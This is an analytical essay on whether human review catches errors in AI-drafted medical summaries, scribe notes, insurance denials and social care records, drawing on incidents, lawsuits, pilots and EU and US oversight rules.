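"Human error" is a fair description of the slip, but the software let a staff member file a version they were still correcting. An NHS worker told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. "One-off" is harder to accept because it implies that the practice's other summaries had no similar errors, and Nolan's report mentions no audit of them.

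Several fairly simple designs could have stopped the error.

| Design | Effect in this case | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Version locking: once a reviewer starts editing, nobody can file the original | The software refuses to save the untouched draft | The reviewer files a half-corrected version |
| Comparison before saving | A final screen lists diabetes, heart disease and the medicines as new to this patient's record | A distracted reviewer clicks past it |
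| Block on coded diagnoses | The diabetes code waits for a clinician to confirm it, even if the text reaches the record | The clinician trusts the summary and doesn't open the hospital letter |
| Automatic check of the sender | The software finds no such hospital or postcode and stops the draft | A false diagnosis appears under a real hospital's name |

Version locking fits this failure best because it does not rely on a person whose attention has just lapsed. The block on codes would protect against more kinds of error, including ones the summariser never notices. It would take some of a clinician's time, though perhaps not much. If a practice received 100 letters a day and five contained a new long-term diagnosis, spending a minute checking each diagnosis against the original letter would take five minutes a day.

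The summary also had the wrong illness, medicines and hospital, so it was hardly worth correcting and the summariser might not have needed to edit it. If the summariser could have rejected it outright, there would have been no original left to save by mistake.

### What happens after signing

Once staff file a summary, later readers will tend to assume that someone checked it. The screening invitation presumably resulted from the false entry, although Nolan could not confirm exactly how.

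Sorin and Klang (2026) argue in *AI Scribe Safety* that researchers should track errors after a clinician signs the note. Another clinician may read the signed note, copy part of it into the next one or summarise it in a referral. Orders, billing codes, disease registries and other AI tools may also draw on it. If an AI scribe gets a dose wrong, the next medication list may repeat the error. If it leaves out the reason for a plan, a later clinician may follow the plan without knowing why. Copying and pasting already spread errors through electronic records this way, and AI scribes are another source of them.

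Sorin and Klang's article is a short commentary with no data on how often errors spread. It cites a comparison by Reddy and colleagues of 11 AI scribes with human note-takers across five standardised primary care visits. The human notes scored higher for thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, which is evidence that the AI drafts have weaknesses, but not that these spread to later documents. Sorin and Klang want studies that trace a note from the visit through the draft and the signed version to later referrals, orders and AI summaries. Researchers would check whether the information was correct when someone reused it, whether anyone had corrected it, and whether it affected care.

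The error in the London case could easily have spread. If the man had thrown the screening letter away, the screening service might have written to his practice that a patient with diabetes had missed his appointment. Annie could have summarised that genuine letter accurately, and a reviewer who compared the two would have found nothing wrong. The man's record would then have contained two documents that mentioned diabetes, and a doctor could reasonably have taken them for independent sources, although both came from the same invented summary.

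At that point, the practice would have to delete the first entry, find every code, letter and summary that drew on it, and tell the outside services that had received them. It can do this reliably only if its software records where each entry came from.

### A line about chemotherapy

Reviewers do catch some of these errors in time. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe using a scribe built into the Epic record system at OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam. After a patient talked about their history of cancer, the scribe's draft contained the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy", which the cardiologists noticed during their review.

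The line misrepresented part of the patient's story as a recommendation from a cardiologist. Another doctor who read it in a signed note might have taken it seriously, since some chemotherapy drugs can damage the heart and oncologists consult cardiologists about them.

The chemotherapy error was also much harder to spot than some of the scribe's other mistakes. The scribe had transcribed pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, as the Dutch word for plant care, and nebivolol, a heart drug, as "patient reports no fun". Any reader would notice that those lines are wrong. The chemotherapy line reads like ordinary medical language, so to catch the error a reviewer has to remember the conversation, or at least consider who would give such advice.

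Meijer and de Jong say specialists tend to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, a habit the two found unsafe with AI drafts. They now recommend reading every line. In their clinic's first evaluation, documentation time per visit was about 30% lower, but waiting for the draft and checking it somewhat lengthened the gap between patients.

Someone who later doubts a line in a signed note may not be able to check it, because the system deletes the recording after a week.

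The scribe can also read the patient's chart, so when a patient mentions a "diuretic", it can fill in the prescribed drug and dose. Meijer and de Jong value this feature, and it probably makes most notes more accurate, but it depends on the chart being right. A scribe that read the London man's record could have put diabetes into his next visit note even if nobody in the room had mentioned it.

### Denials signed in batches

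In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a system at the US health insurer Cigna in which doctors approved decisions without opening the patient's file. The decisions were about payment for care that patients had already received.

Cigna's PxDx system uses a list of tests and procedures that the company accepts for particular illnesses. If a claim's diagnosis and procedure don't match the list, the software marks the claim for denial. A medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, then signs the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

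Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that pace. At two minutes per claim, it would have taken her about two years of full-time work.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care, since they took place after patients had received it. It also disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. Former Cigna doctors confirmed to ProPublica that the company used the system to reject claims quickly.

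At least one of the denials was wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although one would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

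PxDx is a rule-based system, so it gives the same answer whenever it receives the same pair of codes, and it cannot invent a diagnosis. A specialist can check its list of code pairs once, though any mistake in the list will affect every patient with that pair. An LLM can make a new mistake in any draft, so each draft needs its own check. Signing in batches is therefore even riskier with LLM drafts than with PxDx.

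A doctor who checks the list still hasn't reviewed the patient. The list could not reflect van Terheyden's bone pain, and a doctor who signs without opening his file can't consider it.

Changes to the list matter more than any single signature. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to the list a test for nerve damage that it had been paying for without review. Its staff estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test. Good change control requires this kind of estimate beforehand, but ProPublica mentions no estimate of how many of the patients would have needed the test.

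### What the courts have and have not found

Several patients sued Cigna in July 2023. They said their health plans promised a decision by a medical director, but that Cigna had let an algorithm decide. Cigna replied that, even by the patients' account, its doctors used the algorithm.

Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plan's plain language does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which distinguishes approving a decision from merely signing it. But a judge at that stage of a case generally has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so Drozd did not rule on what Cigna's doctors did.

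The judge examined evidence on one factual question and decided it in Cigna's favour. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter, and that there were no such letters for three of the six plaintiffs. Those three offered no evidence to the contrary, so the judge found that PxDx had not handled their claims. He also found that none of the six had adequately identified plan terms entitling them to the benefits they wanted. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in members' interests) go forward in part.

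By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

The case against another large insurer, UnitedHealth, is at an earlier stage, and the two sides disagree about what its software does. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program called nH Predict instead of physicians to refuse cover for care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. The judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue.

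UnitedHealth says the case rests on a "faulty premise" because it does not use nH Predict to decide coverage. The magistrate judge's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) left that question for later. The order cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests a link, but denials could also have risen because UnitedHealth tightened its policies then. The rate also doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong.

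The court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, how its internal AI review board oversaw the tool, and how it evaluated and paid the staff who made care recommendations. Those documents could be more informative than the signatures on the denials. If an employer marked staff down for departing from a tool's output, for example, their approval would be weak evidence that they agreed with it.

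In its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, UnitedHealth Group again calls the allegation false. By then, neither side had questioned any fact witnesses under oath, and the court had not yet considered whether the case could proceed on behalf of other patients.

### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

In the London case, a reviewer recognised an invented diagnosis and still filed it. We don't know how often this happens, because nobody has published how many summaries Annie has produced or how many of them staff have corrected.

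The published cases are almost certainly an undercount, because reviewers correct drafts as part of their normal work and few file an incident report each time. If the summariser had saved the right version, Annie would have made the same mistake, but the public would probably never have heard of "Health City". The chemotherapy line is public only because two cardiologists mentioned it in an article.

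Errors that nobody catches are even less likely to be reported. Diabetes and heart disease look odd in the record of a healthy man in his twenties, but the same summary could have gone unnoticed in a 70-year-old's. The NHS worker who spoke to Nolan similarly said that elderly or less literate patients may not realise anything is wrong. If a summary leaves something out, the patient might not even receive a strange letter to question.

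Patients who notice a problem with a denial may not appeal it. Rogin, reporting for PBS News Hour, cites federal data showing that US health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed only about 0.2% of them, or roughly 100,000. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that an insurer's decisions are sound.

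Organisations also have reasons not to disclose incidents. A practice may fear a complaint, a supplier may fear losing customers, and a company in a lawsuit will be careful about what it says.

Software could record near misses without staff having to fill in another form. If the London practice's system had logged the summariser's first correction and flagged it as a false diagnosis, a manager could have checked whether Annie's other output that week contained made-up information. The log would still contain only errors that someone noticed, so the practice would also need to audit a random sample of the summaries staff had accepted.

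## Pilots and staff accounts from social care

A blood test can show whether someone has diabetes, so the false entry in the London man's record was easy to disprove. Much of what social care staff write down can't be checked with a test like this. English councils use needs assessments to decide what support an adult should receive. These assessments describe how the person lives, what they find difficult and what they want. A care plan might say that a woman likes her bedroom door open at night and stops eating if anyone hurries her.

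A small change of wording in an AI summary can lead to someone losing their support. If a man tells a social worker that he can manage the stairs with his daughter behind him, the summary might say that he "manages the stairs". An official who uses the summary to decide his eligibility could conclude that he needs no help. A false statement about an injury could lead to a safeguarding enquiry, in which the council looks into possible abuse or neglect.

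The reviewer is often a social worker, home manager or senior carer, not a clinician. The man himself may be the best person to check the line about the stairs, but few of the gates described so far would show it to him.

### False warnings and "gibberish"

In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, published a study of AI transcription in social work. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities who had used the tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. CASCAIDr (2026), which advises people on adult social care law, reports that the councils were in England and Scotland and the interviews ran from spring to autumn 2025.

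The tools resemble doctors' ambient scribes. At Newcastle City Council, for example, Magic Notes turns a recorded conversation into a draft transcript and summary. Staff can read and edit both in a web application, then copy or download the text into the council's case system. Magic Notes can't file anything itself, which is a useful safeguard, but the council has to keep the draft separately if it wants an audit trail.

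Many of the social workers Ada interviewed liked the tools and said they saved time, but they also described errors. According to CARE (2026), a Christian campaigning charity, these included "gibberish" and false warnings of suicidal ideation, some of which had reached official records.

As with the scribe's line about chemotherapy, the plausible error is more dangerous. A false warning could lead other professionals to treat someone as a suicide risk for years, unless that person sees the warning and objects.

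The social workers assumed full responsibility for the output, but their views on its reliability and on what "human in the loop" means "vary significantly", according to a passage from the study quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. Eichler's *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (2026) also reports that views vary widely on who is responsible for oversight. Two councils could therefore both truthfully say that staff review every draft, even if staff at one reread the transcripts and staff at the other rarely open them.

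Training doesn't seem to have narrowed these differences. A Community Care article, excerpted in Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools*, reports that practitioners are fully accountable for their use of the tools despite a lack of training and guidance.

Interviews can show that these errors happen, but not how often. The 39 people interviewed already use the tools, so they may be more enthusiastic about them than their colleagues.

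An independent social worker wrote expert reports for a 2026 family court case in which Cornwall Council sought care orders for three children. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026), she left remarks by Microsoft Copilot, the AI assistant she had used, in two of the reports. One remark described a version of the text as shorter and more likely to withstand cross-examination. She told the court that AI had generated the whole of one report from her notes, but maintained that the opinions in it were her own.

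The judge found that the leftover remarks showed inadequate human oversight. The court gave her evidence no significant weight, partly because of how she had used AI and partly because the evidence lacked rigour. The remarks resemble a planted error that is very easy to spot. Someone who misses them could also miss a wrong date, or a sentence that makes a parent sound more hostile than she was.

### What people in the sector say about checking

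In July and August 2026 the Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE), a charity that promotes good practice, held discussions with four technology suppliers and two partner organisations. It also ran a meeting for councils that 54 people attended. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) reports that contributors widely supported having a human in the loop but wanted to know what meaningful review looks like in a busy workplace.

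They were especially concerned about inference, when an AI system interprets what someone said as well as recording it. For example, a woman might mention that she hasn't been out since March, and the summary might call her "socially isolated". A social worker who reads this could suggest a day centre, when the real problem is a broken lift in the woman's building. Someone would have to ask the woman why she hasn't been out, because the summary is a reasonable interpretation of her words and comparing it with the transcript wouldn't reveal the problem.

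Contributors also worried about students and newly qualified staff who use AI before they have learned to record and analyse a case themselves. Someone who has never written an assessment from scratch may not know what a good one contains, and so will find omissions particularly hard to spot. But contributors recognised that banning the tools could lead staff to use them without supervision.

Lacey says that this was not formal research. Suppliers have products to sell, and councils that send people to such a meeting are probably the more interested ones. The briefing doesn't report how many contributors held each view, and SCIE held no separate discussion with people who receive care. The briefing is a good guide to what worries the sector, but it can't show how often reviews fail.

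Social Work England, the profession's regulator, commissioned two pieces of research that took place in spring 2025, according to its page *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*. One of its reports, *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice* (2025), is a rapid literature review, so it didn't test how people check AI suggestions. It recommends that people with experience of receiving social work help to design and evaluate AI systems. Another, *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*, describes awareness of algorithmic bias as low, and reviewers who don't know about this bias are unlikely to look for it.

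The regulator's *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice* describes a discussion in which some hoped that guidance on checking AI output could prevent mistakes before they became disciplinary cases. Others asked whether prescriptive guidance would contradict the principle that social workers are accountable for their own work. The conflict seems smaller than their question suggests, because a rule that social workers must compare every statement about risk with the transcript would still leave them to judge what the person meant.

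Care providers also say that checking takes time. Care England, the University of Oxford and others surveyed 26 care leaders about AI. Lepone (2026) reports in *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* that most used it daily and felt at least somewhat confident with it, despite little formal training. Their new administrative work included checking AI-generated information for accuracy, completeness and bias. Twenty-six people can't represent the sector, but their answers are a reason to ask whether pilots that report large time savings counted this work.

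### Hours saved in Swindon

The best-known pilot took place at Swindon Borough Council, where 19 social workers used Magic Notes in 184 meetings. *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026) reports that the tool cut administrative time by 63%. The average time to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5 hours, and the assessment conversation from 90 minutes to 30. The BBC's *AI software a 'game changer' for social workers* reports 35 minutes instead of 30.

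The 63% figure is probably the fall in write-up time from 4 hours to 1.5, which is 62.5%. Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024) applies it to compiling assessments and logging case notes, so it doesn't cover all the paperwork a social worker does.

None of the published accounts gives checking time separately. The 1.5 hours should include the social worker's own checking if they ran until she submitted the assessment, but may not if they ended when she had a usable draft. If they don't, listening to the whole 30-minute recording to verify the draft would bring the writing-up time to 2 hours and reduce the saving from 63% to 50%. That would still be a large saving, so counting checking time needn't undermine the case for the tool.

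The accounts also report no measure of errors. Socitm's *Magic Notes for adult social care* describes baseline time studies and surveys of practitioners. Beam's *Swindon Borough Council's experience of giving time back to social workers*, which is the supplier's own page, calls the evaluation independent and says that every caseworker wanted to keep the tool. The physicians who trusted their faulty message drafts showed that users' enthusiasm is weak evidence of accuracy.

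An audit would have been practical, since listening to 184 half-hour recordings takes 92 hours, plus the time to compare them with the summaries. Even if the auditor had found no serious errors, the true rate could have been as high as about 1.6%, but other councils would have learned far more from that result than from a satisfaction survey.

The time savings also need a comparison group, because Swindon used two report templates written for the pilot, according to Socitm, and a better template can save time without any AI. The shorter conversations also seem to conflict with the council's statement that social workers could spend more time in meaningful conversations. Perhaps social workers had spent much of each visit taking notes, or used the time they saved to see more people. But a shorter visit also gives people less time to mention their needs, and any need they don't discuss will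 be missing from the summary.

Other pilots have similar gaps. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* reports that weekly administrative time fell by 46% among 20 staff in children's services, and that practitioners reported saving about 11 hours a week. CIPFA's *Solihull Metropolitan Borough Council*, on a 12-week trial of the same product, cautions that it is too early to fully understand the impact of such projects.

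Peterborough's assistant, Hey Geraldine, answers staff questions by drawing on the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist. The government says that it answered more than 1,200 questions and saved about 15 minutes each time, or roughly 300 hours in total. The government doesn't say how the 15 minutes was measured or how many answers were right.

Hey Geraldine's source material needs the same change control as any other shared rule, since outdated advice about a bath seat could reach everyone who asks. Staff can't be relied on to notice that the advice is outdated, since they may have asked because they don't know enough to judge the answer.

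### What government and regulators ask for

On 20 November 2026 the Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care published joint guidance on AI in children's and adults' social care in England. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) describes the guidance as non-statutory, so it creates no new legal duties, though existing law on care and data still applies. The departments wrote it mainly for local authorities, but say its principles also apply to other social care providers. They expect to add further resources.

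Professional oversight is one of the guidance's key principles, along with governance, accountability and data protection. The departments published a separate quick guide for practitioners. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker at the Department for Education, says that the guidance keeps practitioners and their professional judgement central, and that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use". That responsibility matters because social workers can't give themselves more time or training. In its announcement, the government promises practical advice but sets no minimum time for a review and no acceptable error rate.

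Guidance from two months earlier, *Using AI in adult social care* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026), says that if a provider uses AI in care planning, a member of care staff must review the plan for accuracy. It doesn't specify which member of staff. A plan can also be accurate but so general that it would suit many people in the home.

CQC's expectations apply to both health and social care providers in England. It wants AI to support human decisions, not replace them, and staff to have enough training and confidence to use the tools. It expects providers to monitor and evaluate AI outputs continuously as part of "human oversight". A signature on each draft would not meet that expectation by itself, because a manager also needs to look for patterns of error across many drafts. CQC also expects providers to have systems for reporting and investigating problems, and to give people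 clear information about the role of AI in their care.

However, CQC does not approve particular AI products, so a supplier can't offer a care home a CQC-approved review gate. It enforces its existing regulations, including those on safe care and good governance, and says that using AI does not predict a particular rating. It also acknowledges that human oversight can increase workload.

*Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026), from Scotland's care workforce regulator, the SSSC, tells individual workers to check AI recommendations before acting on them, never use AI as their only source of information, and report inaccuracies to a manager straight away. If managers keep those reports, they will have at least a partial record of near misses.

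Some American care operators set their own limits on AI. Senior Housing News' *'Every Vendor Now Sells AI'* (2026) reports that Distinctive Living requires staff to review AI-generated work and keeps clinical decisions under "qualified human oversight". Priority Life Care uses AI mainly for tasks such as staffing and sales reports and doesn't let it make care decisions. Keeping AI out of care decisions avoids most of the risk that someone's care will change without anyone noticing, but operators also lose any help with writing care plans.

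### The missing study of care plans

The Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI in Social Care White Paper* (2025) lists help with care plans among the current uses of generative AI. However, no published study seems to have measured how many errors AI-written plans contain in care homes or home care, or how many of them staff catch. The Department of Health and Social Care calls the evidence that generative AI can create truly personalised plans "currently limited". Results from transcription pilots can't substitute for a study of care plans, because a transcript covers one conversation, while a care plan combines many sources and guides care for months.

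A University of Oxford study of AI scribes in general practice could serve as a model. Groups of GPs and patients will review recordings of consultations, compare the AI summaries with the doctors' notes and discuss the differences. A study of care plans could work like this:

1. Researchers recruit care homes and home-care agencies, and randomly choose whether AI or staff will draft each person's next plan.
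2. An experienced assessor, who hasn't seen the draft, reads the full record and talks to the person and someone who knows them well. She lists their needs, wishes and current clinical instructions.
3. Staff review each draft as they normally would, while the software records their edits and the time they take.
4. A randomly chosen half of the people then go through the staff-approved version and correct it, with a relative if they wish.
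5. Raters who don't know who wrote the plans compare every version with the assessor's list and count the errors.
6. The researchers correct any serious error that remains before carers use the plan.
7. Over the next three months, they observe whether carers follow it.

The staff-written plans are essential for comparison, because staff also leave things out and copy entries from the wrong resident. If one AI draft in five contained a serious error, 500 drafts would yield about 100 errors, enough to estimate the staff's catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. If staff caught half of them, only about 25 of the 50 remaining errors would reach people who check their own plans, enough for a rough estimate of those people's catch rate, to within about 20 points.

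A study that planted errors would need fewer plans, but it would show residents false statements about themselves. The researchers would also have to correct serious errors before anyone acted on them, so the study couldn't measure how much harm those errors cause.

### Residents and relatives as checkers

g-AMIE, the history-taking chatbot, gave patients a summary and invited corrections before a physician saw the case. A care home could do the same with a plan, but a resident can't check every line equally well.

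| Kind of statement | Example | Who should check it |
|---|---|---|
| A wish or routine | "Prefers a shower in the evening" | The resident |
| Something that happened | "Fell twice last winter" | The resident or a relative, and the records |
| An inference | "Socially isolated" | A practitioner, after asking the resident |
| A clinical instruction | "Level 5, minced and moist" | The therapist |
| A decision about support | "Two care visits a day" | The official with authority to decide, who also records any disagreement |

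The software could label each statement this way and send it to the right person. A resident who approves her evening routine would then not appear to have approved her diet as well.

If staff read out a whole plan and ask "Is that right?", the resident will probably say yes to be polite. It would be better to ask about her evenings first and then compare her answer with the draft, so that the AI's wording doesn't influence what she says. Staff should also ask her what is missing. At 15 minutes per resident, each round of reviews would take ten hours in a home with 40 residents, so the home might reserve these reviews for new plans and significant changes.

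A resident with advanced dementia may not be able to discuss a written plan, but she may still show clearly that she dislikes the shower. Relatives can describe her history and habits, but they can be out of date or mistaken, as Margaret Taylor's husband was when he believed that her diet restriction had been lifted. Relatives may also have no legal authority to decide for the resident, and staff must not show a relative a draft that records a concern about that relative's behaviour.

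People can only check AI text if they know it exists. SSSC tells care workers to get consent from the people they support when using AI in their care. Swindon Borough Council's *Privacy Notices*, by contrast, say that the council has a statutory basis for collecting personal data and doesn't need to ask permission. Either way, a council can still give people the AI summary and a simple way to correct it.

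According to slides from the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School, members of the public were quite happy with an AI note-taker as long as a human checked its output, but strongly disliked having no human in the loop, especially in social care. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, note that researchers have paid much less attention to the public's views than to those of staff.

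A resident who depends on her carers may also be reluctant to tell them they have got something wrong. Lacey's contributors raised a similar concern, that consent may mean little when someone relies on a service. For the most important parts of a plan, the home could ask an independent advocate to go through the draft with her, without the carers in the room.

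## Who is responsible for an approval

The social workers interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute accepted full responsibility for what their AI tools wrote. Whether they should have to is partly a legal question. A law can require that a person approve an AI draft, that this person be able to check it properly, or that somebody show that the checks work. Recent rules in Europe and the United States mostly cover the first two and rarely require evidence that the checks work.

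### What the rules require of a reviewer

In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many AI products regulated as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that supplies such a system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it.

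Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, so an AI-drafted medicine order does not need a second reviewer under this rule. Oversight must be effective, so a regulator might object to a system whose errors nobody notices, but the article does not set the share of errors that reviewers must catch or require the supplier to measure it.

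The AI Act's requirement on awareness of automation bias is weak. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects design and working context as causes of the bias. A nurse who has read a warning in the manual still has just as many suggestions to review. Hospitals have duties too. According to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, they must appoint qualified people to supervise each high-risk system and give them the authority and technical means to intervene.

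These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Meanwhile, the EU's existing device law has no specific requirement for human oversight, according to *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a radiology case study.

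The US guidance instead covers which software the FDA regulates. Decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the fourth is that the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that she relies mainly on her own judgement.

The FDA recommends that suppliers meet this criterion by describing in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in validation studies. The software should also show what is missing or unexpected in the patient's data. For the woman on the level 5 diet, it would show the nurse that the week's notes contain nothing about texture.

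The FDA says software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The same reasoning could apply to a long queue. A nurse with one hour to review 80 non-urgent drafts has 45 seconds for each, but the guidance covers only the urgency of the decision. The guidance is also non-binding. Usability testing could show whether professionals can review the advice, but the guidance mentions it only for "some cases".

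A product's legal status can depend on who is meant to read its output. One of the FDA's examples is software that drafts a treatment plan for patients with cognitive impairment. A professional should then review, revise and finalise the plan. Software that gives its recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device.

California's AB 3030 requires a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information to tell them so and explain how to reach a human, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message, according to the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory. A physician who breaks the law answers to the state's medical boards (California Legislature, 2024). But the exemption sets no standard for the review, so a physician who reads a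 draft, misses its error and sends it would still qualify.

Arizona's HB 2175, enacted in 2025, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually before the insurer denies a claim as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials in ten seconds, which could hardly meet that standard. But the law does not require insurers to show how often their directors catch a wrong denial.

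| Rule | Does it require a person? | Does it require competent review? | Does it require evidence that review works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk systems | The system must make it possible | No |
| FDA guidance | Yes, if the software is to stay outside the device rules | The software should make it possible | Usability testing in some cases |
| California AB 3030 | No, but a licensed reviewer removes the duty to disclose | It sets no standard | No |
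| Arizona HB 2175 | Yes, a medical director | Yes, with independent judgement | No |

England's joint guidance on AI in social care likewise asks for professional oversight but no evidence that it works.

### How an approver can weaken other protections

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people against decisions "based solely on automated processing". Ankolekar (2026) explains in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that this protection includes a right to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. Most clinical AI falls outside Article 22 because a clinician formally makes the decision. The human oversight that should protect patients may therefore weaken their claim to an explanation.

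Suppose a council in an EU country uses software to assess a man's needs, and the software recommends refusing him home visits. If the software sends the refusal itself, he can invoke Article 22 of the GDPR. If an official clicks "approve" after three seconds, the council can argue that a person decided. The man may then have lost his right to ask for the software's reasons, even if the official knows nothing about them.

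The legal effect of a reviewer's click depends on how courts interpret "solely" in Article 22. In the Cigna case, Judge Drozd did not accept that pushing a button turns an algorithm's decision into a doctor's, although he was interpreting an insurance plan rather than Article 22. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. So a clinic can't be sure that token reviews take its decisions outside Article 22.

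The EU's AI Act gives patients a separate way to get an explanation if the system is high-risk, but Ankolekar points out that neither law specifies what a meaningful explanation requires. A clinician who has already deferred to the software may simply pass on its conclusion.

AB 3030 makes a similar exchange, because a review removes the patient's right to be told about the AI. A decent argument for this is that clinics would have less reason to pay someone to review messages if reviewed and unreviewed ones had to carry the same disclaimer. But an earlier version of the bill, which a California Assembly committee analysed, kept the disclaimer on reviewed messages and allowed it to mention the review, so patients could have been told about both. The final law doesn't require clinics to tell patients about either when a message has been reviewed, even though physicians in the patient-message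 experiment missed about two-thirds of the planted errors.

### Why defenders want a named professional

People can defend the human check without claiming that it catches every error, because a professional can know things that no record contains, such as the broken lift that explains why a woman has stopped going out. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, cites Bakken's argument that the complexity of clinical reasoning and the context of patients' care require human involvement. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* gives clinicians' situational awareness as one reason AI can't currently replace them.

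A professional can also answer for the decision. She can lose her licence, and the patient can ask her for reasons. Patients seem to care about this. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, most patients focused on who would help if a prediction was wrong or caused distress. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary. A health service has reason to respect patients' wish for oversight, although that wish is not evidence that oversight catches errors.

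The reviewer can also refuse an order, so requiring her approval before any order takes effect provides at least one chance to stop a bad one. A reviewer who catches 30% of errors still stops 24 of the 80 in the clinics' weekly drafts.

### The charge that review is symbolic

*Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) reproduces the summary of a *Lancet* Viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, who argue that human-in-the-loop oversight works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". One of their reasons, which also came up in the experiments, is that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from properly questioning AI output.

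Their other reasons concern inequality. AI can amplify inequities on a very large scale, and a single reviewer, presumed neutral in oversight models, can't detect harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

Even an excellent reviewer may be unable to detect a pattern of errors from her own cases. Suppose an AI scribe leaves out pain in 3% of notes overall, but in 6% of notes about older women who speak through an interpreter. A doctor who sees 50 such women in a year would expect about three omissions instead of one or two, and she could not distinguish that difference from chance. A hospital that audited 2,000 of these women's notes would expect about 120 omissions instead of 60, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

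Doctors who edit AI notes do fix wrong doses, wrong diagnoses and invented treatments, so "symbolic" is too strong a word for how their review handles errors in a single draft. The criticism is fairer when an organisation treats this partial protection as complete. Abulibdeh and colleagues also warn that oversight that depends on people always being available is unrealistic in many poorer countries, where clinicians have extremely large numbers of patients, and may add to the risk.

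*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, May 2026) puts more weight on fairness, arguing that the approach shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In its example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have unnecessary and harmful treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for delaying cancer treatment if the tool turns out to be right.

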